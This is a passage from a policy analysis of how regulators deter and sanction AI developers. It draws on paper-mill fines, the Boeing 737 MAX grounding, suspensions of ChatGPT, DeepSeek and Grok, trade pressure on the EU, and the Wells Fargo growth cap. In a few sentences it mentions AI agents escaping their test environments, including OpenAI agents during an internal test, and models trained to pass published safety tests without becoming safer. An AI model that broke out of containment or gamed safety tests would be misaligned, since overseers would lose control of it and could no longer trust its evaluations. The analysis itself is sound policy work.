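The most useful measurements come from water pollution. *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance* (Shimshack and Ward, 2005) studied 217 large US pulp and paper mills, which had to report their discharges every month. Its main analysis, covering 1990 to 1996, compared the mills' compliance after a regulator had imposed a fine with their compliance at other times, adjusting for differences between mills and states and for the possibility that inspectors targeted likely offenders.

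The dataset contains only 24 fines for these violations, averaging $48,000. Yet an additional fine cut the rate of violations across the state by about two-thirds in the following year. Other mills improved almost as much as the fined mill. The economists concluded that each fine strengthened the regulator's reputation for punishing violations. This reputational effect alone fell from about 64% in the first year to 27% in the second.

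The study also examined 44 non-monetary actions, mostly formal orders, notices of noncompliance and consent orders. These had no detectable effect on compliance, either at the mill concerned or at others. But they were much milder than a suspension or withdrawal, since a mill that received a notice could keep operating and the notice did not directly cost it any money. Shutdowns were not among the common measures in the study, so the result is weak evidence about their effect.

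Another weakness of the study is its small sample of 24 fines, issued by only eight of the 23 regulators. A fine might also have coincided with a broader crackdown that the data did not capture. And because the mills reported their own pollution, some might have responded to a fine by hiding violations. The economists found no signs of this when they checked, for instance, whether mills reported more pollution when an inspector was present.

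Other research is more favorable to non-monetary measures. Shimshack and Ward mention an earlier study of American steel plants, by Wayne Gray and Mary Deily, in which compliance improved after such actions, though the study did not include fines. Gray and Shadbegian (2005), in *When and Why Do Plants Comply?*, found that paper mills owned by larger firms responded less to inspections than other mills, but more to other enforcement actions. This is mildly encouraging for regulators of large AI companies, which may also take a formal action more seriously than an inspection.

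The paper-mill results suggest that regulators deter by acting visibly and repeatedly, which casts doubt on the idea that an unused last resort can keep companies compliant for decades. If the effect of a real fine fades within two years, a withdrawal power that no regulator has ever used may not deter developers for long. A regulator could still keep the threat credible by using the lower steps of the pyramid often enough to show that it is willing to escalate.

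Frontier AI differs from paper-making in ways that make deterrence harder. Regulators can measure a mill's discharges every month against a numerical limit, but a developer's testing failures may stay secret, and its lawyers can dispute whether they were breaches. However, there are only a few frontier developers, and they watch each other closely, so a sanction against one would probably get the attention of the rest.

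### The cost of grounding the 737 MAX

Boeing's experience shows how much more a stop order can cost than a fine. Regulators grounded its best-selling aircraft, the 737 MAX, for 20 months after two crashes killed 346 people. KVIA's *Boeing’s 737 Max debacle could be the most expensive corporate blunder ever* adds up the direct costs that Boeing had disclosed by November 2020:

| Cost | Amount |
|---|---|
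| Compensation to airlines and other customers | $8.6 billion |
| Higher costs of the 737 MAX programme | $6.3 billion |
| Unusual production costs | $5 billion |
| Total, including storage, pilot training, software and a victims' fund | $20.7 billion |

Boeing (2020) reported that its commercial aircraft deliveries fell from 806 in 2018 to 380 in 2019, and its revenue fell from $101.1 billion to $76.6 billion. Airlines also cancelled hundreds of orders in 2020, though the pandemic was partly responsible.

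Prosecutors accused Boeing of misleading regulators about the 737 MAX. The company settled in January 2021 and paid a criminal penalty of $243.6 million (Fortune, 2021). The disclosed costs of grounding the aircraft were about 85 times as large. American Machinist's *Boeing's 737 MAX Plea Deal Approved* reports that a later agreement brought the total criminal fine to $487.2 million. The disclosed grounding costs were still more than 40 times that total.

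The comparison somewhat overstates how much more the grounding cost Boeing than the criminal penalty did. Boeing would have had to redesign the faulty software anyway, and many passengers and airlines would have avoided the aircraft even if regulators had let it fly. The 2021 settlement also went well beyond the criminal penalty, totaling $2.5 billion, most of it money Boeing had already set aside to compensate airlines. Even so, the grounding clearly cost Boeing more than the settlement did.

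It is much less clear that the prospect of a grounding deterred Boeing. American regulators had grounded its 787 in 2013, so managers knew it could happen. They may have thought another grounding very unlikely, or may never have connected that risk with what employees were telling regulators about the 737 MAX.

The cost did not guarantee good behaviour afterwards either. In January 2024 a panel blew off a 737 MAX in flight, and that May prosecutors said Boeing had violated the 2021 agreement (Fortune, 2024). Boeing might have been even more careless without the grounding, which we cannot tell from one company's history. But the case suggests that even a loss of more than $20 billion does not reliably make a company comply.

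Boeing might have feared a conviction more than another fine. Michigan Public (2021) reported that a conviction would have barred the company from future government contracts, and Boeing's defence and space division brought in $26.2 billion in 2019. Prosecutors spared the company a conviction in 2021. Fortune (2025) reported that in 2025 they moved to drop the charge in return for more than $1.1 billion in payments and investments. The threat of losing government work probably gave prosecutors leverage, much as the enforcement pyramid predicts. It also gave them a reason to avoid a conviction, since the government depends on Boeing's aircraft and the company employs many people who had nothing to do with the fraud.

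### Evidence from AI companies

Researchers have modeled deterrence of AI companies but have not yet measured it. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), audits and fines lead a model provider to invest more in safety, though they also reduce profits and might slow the adoption of AI. But the paper assumes perfect enforcement, and fines and withdrawal orders differ largely in how likely they are to be enforced.

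Individual cases mostly show whether a sanctioned company corrected its conduct, not whether the threat of a sanction prevented a breach. Italy's suspension of ChatGPT, for example, changed OpenAI's practices but apparently did not deter DeepSeek from similar privacy breaches less than two years later. The fine against OpenAI, announced a month before DeepSeek's app took off, apparently did not deter it either. DeepSeek denied that European law applied to it, so it may have expected neither kind of sanction to hurt it. Large fines have a mixed record too, since the FTC accused Facebook of new breaches four years after their $5 billion settlement.

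Measuring deterrence would be difficult with so few developers and sanctions. A regulator that investigates more will also discover more breaches, so breaches may appear to rise even as companies become more careful. Shimshack and Ward could separate changes in compliance from changes in detection because mills reported their pollution every month, whether or not an inspector came. Frontier developers publish no comparable record of their safety failures. Until they do, researchers will struggle to tell whether a year with few recorded breaches means that developers complied or that their breaches went undetected.

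## When regulators use these powers and when they hold back

Developers can look at what authorities have done so far to judge how seriously to take the threat of an order. In the table below, the trigger is the event that led the authority to act, such as a data leak, a product launch or a missed deadline.

| Authority and target | Legal ground | Trigger to order | Duration | Breach found? | What ended it |
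|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy's Garante, ChatGPT (2023) | Privacy | 10 days | 4 weeks | Alleged; a court annulled the later decision | OpenAI met conditions for return |
| Garante, DeepSeek (2025) | Privacy | 2 days | No end date | Provisionally | No announced end |
| South Korea's privacy commission, DeepSeek (2025) | Privacy | About a month | 10 weeks | Yes, during the suspension | Partial compliance |
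| Indonesia's communications ministry, Grok (2026) | Prohibited content | About 2 weeks | 22 days | Alleged | Letter describing safeguards |
| Malaysia's communications regulator, Grok (2026) | Obscene content | About 2 weeks | 12 days | Alleged | New safeguards |
| Amsterdam court, Grok (2026) | Images made without consent | About 3 months | Open-ended | Yes | Part ends once xAI fixes the fault |
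| US Commerce Department, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (2026) | Export control | 3 days after launch | 18 days | No | New filter and promises |
| Pentagon, Anthropic (2026) | Supply-chain security | Day of the deadline | Continues in part | No | A court struck down part |
| FTC, Rite Aid (2023) | Consumer protection | Over 3 years after the practice stopped | 5 years | Alleged, then settled | Fixed term |
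| California, OpenAI (2026) | Nuisance, unfair competition | No order after 4 months | | Alleged | |
| European Commission, OpenAI and Anthropic (2026) | AI Act | No order after 4 months | | No | |

### Why some orders came quickly

Seven of these measures came within about a month. Five had narrow grounds, such as a missing privacy notice or an obscene picture. Officials could impose all seven without first getting a court's approval. Most of the products were new or easy to replace. ChatGPT was four months old when Italy suspended it, and Fable 5's users could switch to Anthropic's older models.

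The Commerce order is a partial exception to this pattern, because its grounds were broad and its legal basis was doubtful. But Lutnick did not have to defend the order before issuing it, and narrow grounds probably matter most to a regulator that expects to have to justify its decision soon afterwards.

The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic fits this pattern even less well, because US agencies had used Claude since 2024 and replacing it was a considerable task. However, the Pentagon was acting partly as a customer, and a customer can choose to take on that work itself, whereas a regulator imposes it on others.

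Regulators have sometimes issued no order even when every condition for a quick one was present. The European Commission did not use interim measures against Grok in January 2026, although it could have done so on much the same evidence as Indonesia and Malaysia. X had already restricted the tool when the Commission opened its case. In 2023 every EU country's privacy authority had the power that Italy's Garante used against ChatGPT, but the others investigated and left the service running.

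The Garante may be more willing than its counterparts to stop a service. It had already barred the companion chatbot Replika from using Italians' data in February 2023, and it acted against DeepSeek two years later. A law that permits quick action may therefore produce very different results depending on which regulator applies it. There are too few cases to tell how much of the difference comes from the law and how much from the people applying it.

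### Harm to users, thin staff and the courts

The most defensible reason for holding back is that an order hurts people who did nothing wrong. Europeans depend heavily on American AI. *The EU AI Act's Costs to American Innovation* (Nagrath, 2026), an article for a technology-policy think tank critical of the Act, reports that chatbots developed in the United States receive more than 95% of European chatbot traffic. More than 76% of German companies that use AI rely on American models.

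These figures measure dependence on American companies as a group. If the Commission withdrew one company's model, most customers could switch to another American model, though some would have to rebuild their software. The Commission is reportedly preparing to proceed against both OpenAI and Anthropic, and withdrawing both companies' best models at the same time would be far more disruptive. Waiting may make a withdrawal order harder to justify, because customers build more on a model every month.

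A shortage of technical staff is a better excuse for not testing a model than for not acting. The AI Office is small, but the Commission can appoint outside experts to evaluate a model. One weakness of this option is that many such experts also work for developers or depend on them for access to models. The privacy regulators in the table did not need to test a model, and in the cases involving escaped agents, much of the evidence comes from the developers' own reports.

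Regulators also fear losing in court. A defeat can cost an agency money and make its next threat less believable. The Garante lost its whole case over the fine against OpenAI, and in California the US government lost most of its case over the Pentagon's designation.

However, that designation is the only order in the table that a court is known to have struck down, in whole or in part. Companies have usually preferred to negotiate, and most of the orders ended before a court could have ruled on them. Short orders therefore carry little legal risk for the regulator, but if a regulator never defends an order in court, neither it nor the companies it supervises learn how far its power extends.

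An order can damage officials politically even if nobody overturns it. *Trump's Anthropic and OpenAI restrictions come under fire* (Combs, 2026) reported that criticism mounted within weeks after the US government restricted Anthropic's models and pressed OpenAI to limit its own. Officials who do nothing face less immediate criticism, at least until a disaster, which is probably a common reason for restraint, though a bad one.

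### Trade pressure from Washington

The European Commission has another worry, because most of the companies it supervises are American and the US government treats European technology rules as grounds for a trade dispute.

In December 2025 the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) warned that American law permits "fees or restrictions on foreign services". According to Accounting Today's *US threatens to retaliate against EU firms over digital tax*, the office named several European companies that had enjoyed free access to the American market, including the French AI developer Mistral AI. USTR (2026) published its annual report on foreign trade barriers on March 31, 2026. According to *Trump's Updated "Special Book"* (St. Louis, 2026), a critical account from the consumer group Public Citizen, the report included the AI Act, as it had the year before.

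In July, twenty-five members of Congress asked President Trump to investigate the Digital Markets Act and the Digital Services Act, which they said fell disproportionately on American companies. The Commission has consistently rejected that claim (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules*). On July 23 the Commission fined Google €890 million under the Digital Markets Act. The next day Trump announced an investigation and predicted "a substantial TARIFF" (Superville and Binkley, 2026, *Trump says the US will investigate EU trade practices*).

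Trump invoked Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which lets the US Trade Representative investigate foreign practices it considers unfair and respond with tariffs, import restrictions or the withdrawal of trade concessions (Ingham, 2026, *Trump orders 301 investigation into EU over Google's €890m fine*). The retaliation need not target technology. A trade specialist quoted by 冯 (2026), in *特朗普威胁对欧盟加征巨额报复性关税，为何又是"301调查"？*, pointed out that European exporters with no direct connection to the dispute could suffer most. The Commission might therefore face objections from carmakers and winegrowers before it withdrew an AI model.

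These threats targeted competition rules, content rules and digital taxes, and none was a response to the AI Office's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic. The Section 301 findings that USTR (2026) announced against 14 economies in November concerned excess manufacturing capacity.

There is also decent evidence that the Commission can withstand the pressure. In September 2025, Trump threatened a Section 301 investigation after the EU fined Google about $3.5 billion (Washington Times, 2025). The Commission still fined X that December and Google again the following July. Even ITIF's *Trump Admin Is Right to Use Section 301* (2026), which supports retaliation, complains that EU policymakers "either don't listen or don't care".

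The pressure may still have had less visible effects. ITIF's *The Case for Using Section 301 to Retaliate Against Discriminatory EU Policies* (2026) quotes US trade representative Jamieson Greer saying in April that the Commission was discussing the Digital Markets Act with Washington "really for the first time ever". The July fine was about 0.25% of Alphabet's annual revenue, while the Act allows up to 10%. Regulators seldom impose the maximum, so the size of the fine is weak evidence that the pressure worked, and outsiders cannot see which cases the Commission delayed or dropped.

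The form of a sanction against an AI developer could affect how the United States reacts. Trump called the fines robbery, and Greer complained that the fines on Google alone exceeded 2% of the EU's budget. An order to add safeguards would send no money to Brussels, and it would avoid Nagrath's objection that the EU calculates fines on a company's worldwide revenue even when AI is a small part of its business. A withdrawal order would draw a different complaint, because it would shut an American product out of the European market, much as a trade barrier does. Requiring the developer to fix the problem is therefore probably the least provocative option.

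The US government also weakened its own argument when it took two of Anthropic's models away from European customers on security grounds in June 2026. It would now struggle to claim that restricting such a model must be protectionist. But the Commission responded to the June order by warning that measures against AI risks should not discriminate against partners, as Xinhua's *EU official says Europe not security risk after U.S. AI access cut* (2026) reported. Washington could quote that warning back if the Commission withdrew only American models.

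### Reliance on the models for public services and defence

Governments increasingly depend on the models they might have to withdraw. The EU's cybersecurity agency has been testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra. A model that helps attackers find software flaws can also help defenders find them. If the Commission withdrew such a model, European hospitals and power companies might lose a tool for repairing their systems while attackers elsewhere kept theirs. Commission vice-president Virkkunen said that the June shutdown "underlines the need for Europe's technological sovereignty", but European substitutes would take years to build.

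A regulator can reduce this harm by exempting trusted users, as Lutnick eventually did with Mythos 5. A European regulator that withdraws a model could similarly let national cybersecurity teams keep using it.

Such exemptions work well when the danger comes from malicious customers, but less well when it comes from the model itself. An agent that tends to break out of its environment might also do so inside a power company, where it would probably cause more damage than in an ordinary office. Heavy reliance on the model is then a reason to correct the fault quickly, although the regulator might prefer to restrict the model's permissions and keep the rest of the service running.

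Reliance also gives the developer bargaining power. A company that supplies a government's cyber defence can expect more leniency from regulators than one that sells a chatbot for writing emails. The government can limit that power by keeping a second supplier, which would also protect it if a developer went bankrupt or chose to leave the market.

### The unused power to suspend a platform

The European Commission has never publicly sought to temporarily suspend a platform under the Digital Services Act, although the Act has applied to the largest platforms since August 2023. It has instead used fines, binding commitments and investigations, as in the cases described in Loyens & Loeff's *The Commission takes the lead*.

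The conditions for a suspension are very strict. Under Article 82, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 4 (Art. 49 — 88)*, the Commission can ask the regulator in the platform's home country to act only after exhausting its own powers to end the breach. The breach must also persist and cause serious harm that no other EU or national power could prevent.

That regulator cannot suspend the platform either. Under Article 51 of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022), it must first make the company's managers produce a plan to end the breach. If they do too little, it can ask a judge to restrict access, but only if the breach involves a crime that threatens people's lives or safety. A restriction lasts four weeks, and the judge may allow extensions. In Ireland, where many large platforms have their European base, the regulator applies to the High Court for an order making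 internet providers block the service, according to legalblog.ie's *Digital Services Enforcement*.

Politicians have sometimes made the power sound easier to use than it is. During the French riots of summer 2023, Thierry Breton, then the commissioner responsible, suggested that platforms could be banned if they failed to remove calls to violence. After civil society groups objected, Breton explained that suspension would be a last resort and that the courts would decide on it.

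This power may have gone unused because no case has met its conditions, so its disuse does not show that officials are timid. The Commission also has a milder power, interim measures, and threatening to use it was enough to make TikTok back down over its rewards scheme. Regulators may leave a power unused because they are afraid to use it, because the law makes it nearly unusable, or because companies give way first.

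Article 93 of the AI Act does not require the Commission to exhaust its other powers or go through a national court before restricting an AI model. If the Commission never restricts one, the wording of the law will be a less convincing explanation than if those steps were required.

Legislators have weakened some powers before anyone used them. New York weakened the RAISE Act's penalties, and California left a general power to seek injunctions out of SB 53. In both states, developers objected to costs they could estimate, while the harm the powers might prevent was still hypothetical.

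### A growth cap in place of a closure

Wells Fargo was too important a bank to close, so the US Federal Reserve limited its growth instead. Under pressure to meet sales targets, the bank's employees had opened millions of accounts without customers' permission. Authorities fined the bank $185 million in 2016, but the Federal Reserve concluded that its problems went well beyond the fake accounts. On February 2, 2018, the Federal Reserve barred Wells Fargo from growing beyond the $1.95 trillion in assets it had held at the end of 2017.

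Wells Fargo could keep taking deposits and making loans within that limit. To have the cap lifted, it had to draw up plans to improve board oversight and risk management, get the Federal Reserve to approve them, carry them out, and pass an independent review. The Federal Reserve loosened the cap in April 2020 so the bank could make emergency loans to small businesses during the pandemic.

The Federal Reserve's cap on Wells Fargo's assets lasted more than seven years, until June 3, 2025. Meanwhile, the assets of JPMorgan Chase, the bank's largest rival, grew from about $2.5 trillion to about $4 trillion. A harsher sanction might have made Wells Fargo correct its management faster, but customers kept their accounts under the cap, and the Federal Reserve could wait until it was satisfied. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, had much less room to wait with ChatGPT.

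A regulator could apply the same idea to a frontier developer by barring it from taking new customers. Existing users would be unaffected, but the developer would lose new business to its rivals. South Korea's suspension of DeepSeek downloads worked similarly. The regulator would need to define "customer" carefully, because the ban could have almost no effect if a software company that already used the model added a million users of its own.

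Barring new releases would be more severe. The developer could keep selling its current models but could not launch another until an outside assessor had approved its testing. Since frontier developers replace their models every few months, even a short bar could leave a developer far behind its competitors. The order would have to allow security fixes and specify how much a developer may change a model before it counts as new. The bar might also keep customers on an older model that was less safe than its replacement.

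The closest equivalent of the cap on a bank's assets would be a limit on the computing power a developer uses. A regulator could check compliance against electricity use and cloud bills. However, developers keep finding ways to get more from the same hardware, so a fixed limit would constrain them less each year. A dollar limit on assets does not have quite the same problem.

None of these caps suits an immediate danger. If a model is already helping people attack hospitals, freezing the number of customers leaves the attackers connected. A bar on releases would not have prevented OpenAI's agents from escaping during an internal test in July. The nearest equivalent to a cap in that case would be a bar on new hacking tests until the company could contain them. A cap is a better response to a developer whose safety management has failed repeatedly but whose current models are tolerable.

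The European Commission could probably bar a provider from taking new customers for an existing model, because Article 93 lets it ask a provider to restrict a model's supply. Barring a company's future models would be harder to justify, because the article is about models already on the market. An American state or the FTC could obtain either measure in a settlement if the developer preferred that to a trial.

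### Suspensions in China

China's rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, let regulators warn a provider, order corrections and, if it refuses or the breach is serious, suspend the service. An earlier draft also included fines and an express power to terminate a service, but the final version dropped both and left fines to other laws. Regulators have used suspension against small companies. In 2024, for example, officials in Nanchuan, a district of Chongqing, made an AI writing website suspend its writing function for 15 days after it produced prohibited content. In June 2025 the national internet regulator reported acting against more than 3,500 AI products, including apps and agents, in the first stage of a campaign against misuse. There is no well-documented case of a regulator suspending a leading developer's main chatbot under these rules. This may be because large providers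 must pass a security assessment and register before launch, so officials can settle many disputes before a service has users. The Chinese record also supports the idea that authorities most readily stop services that are easy to replace, but it offers limited evidence about safety enforcement because the rules mainly control content.

### What would make regulators readier to act

A regulator is more likely to act if it has milder options than withdrawal. It could begin by limiting one function or barring new customers, and impose harsher sanctions only if the developer did not respond. Each mild order would also give its staff practice in drafting orders, monitoring compliance and lifting restrictions. However, a developer could delay harsher sanctions by making a small concession at every step, so the regulator should be free to skip steps in an emergency.

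Published triggers for sanctions would help officials resist pressure from both sides. Suppose a regulator announced that it would suspend any model that enabled amateurs to take over a power company's control system in a specified test. A developer could run the test before release, and a foreign government would find it harder to call the suspension discriminatory if the same test applied to every company. If a model failed and officials did nothing, they would have to explain why. Developers might train their models to pass the published test without making them safer, so the regulator would need to keep some test questions secret and retain the power to act on unlisted dangers.

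A time limit reduces the harm a mistaken order can do. An order that expires after 30 days unless the regulator renews it with fresh reasons is easier to issue on incomplete evidence than one with no end date. But a developer might try to wait out a short order, so the regulator must be able to renew it for as long as the danger remains. The FRONTIER Act takes this approach with its final orders.

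If a judge or an independent panel had to review an emergency order within a week, a developer would have less reason to treat it as arbitrary, and officials could act on good but incomplete evidence, knowing that the reviewers would soon correct an error. The reviewers would need access to secret evidence and some technical help. Without that access and help, they might defer to the government in every case, as judges often do on national security.

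Regulators should also know in advance how a model would be restored, since Fable 5's return was uneven. A developer could rehearse a withdrawal by cutting off a few volunteer customers for an hour, moving them to an older model, and then restoring the original on every cloud service it uses. The rehearsal would show which customers had no fallback and how long they needed to recover. Officials could then weigh the danger against an interruption they understood, and would have less reason to wait for certainty before ordering a withdrawal.
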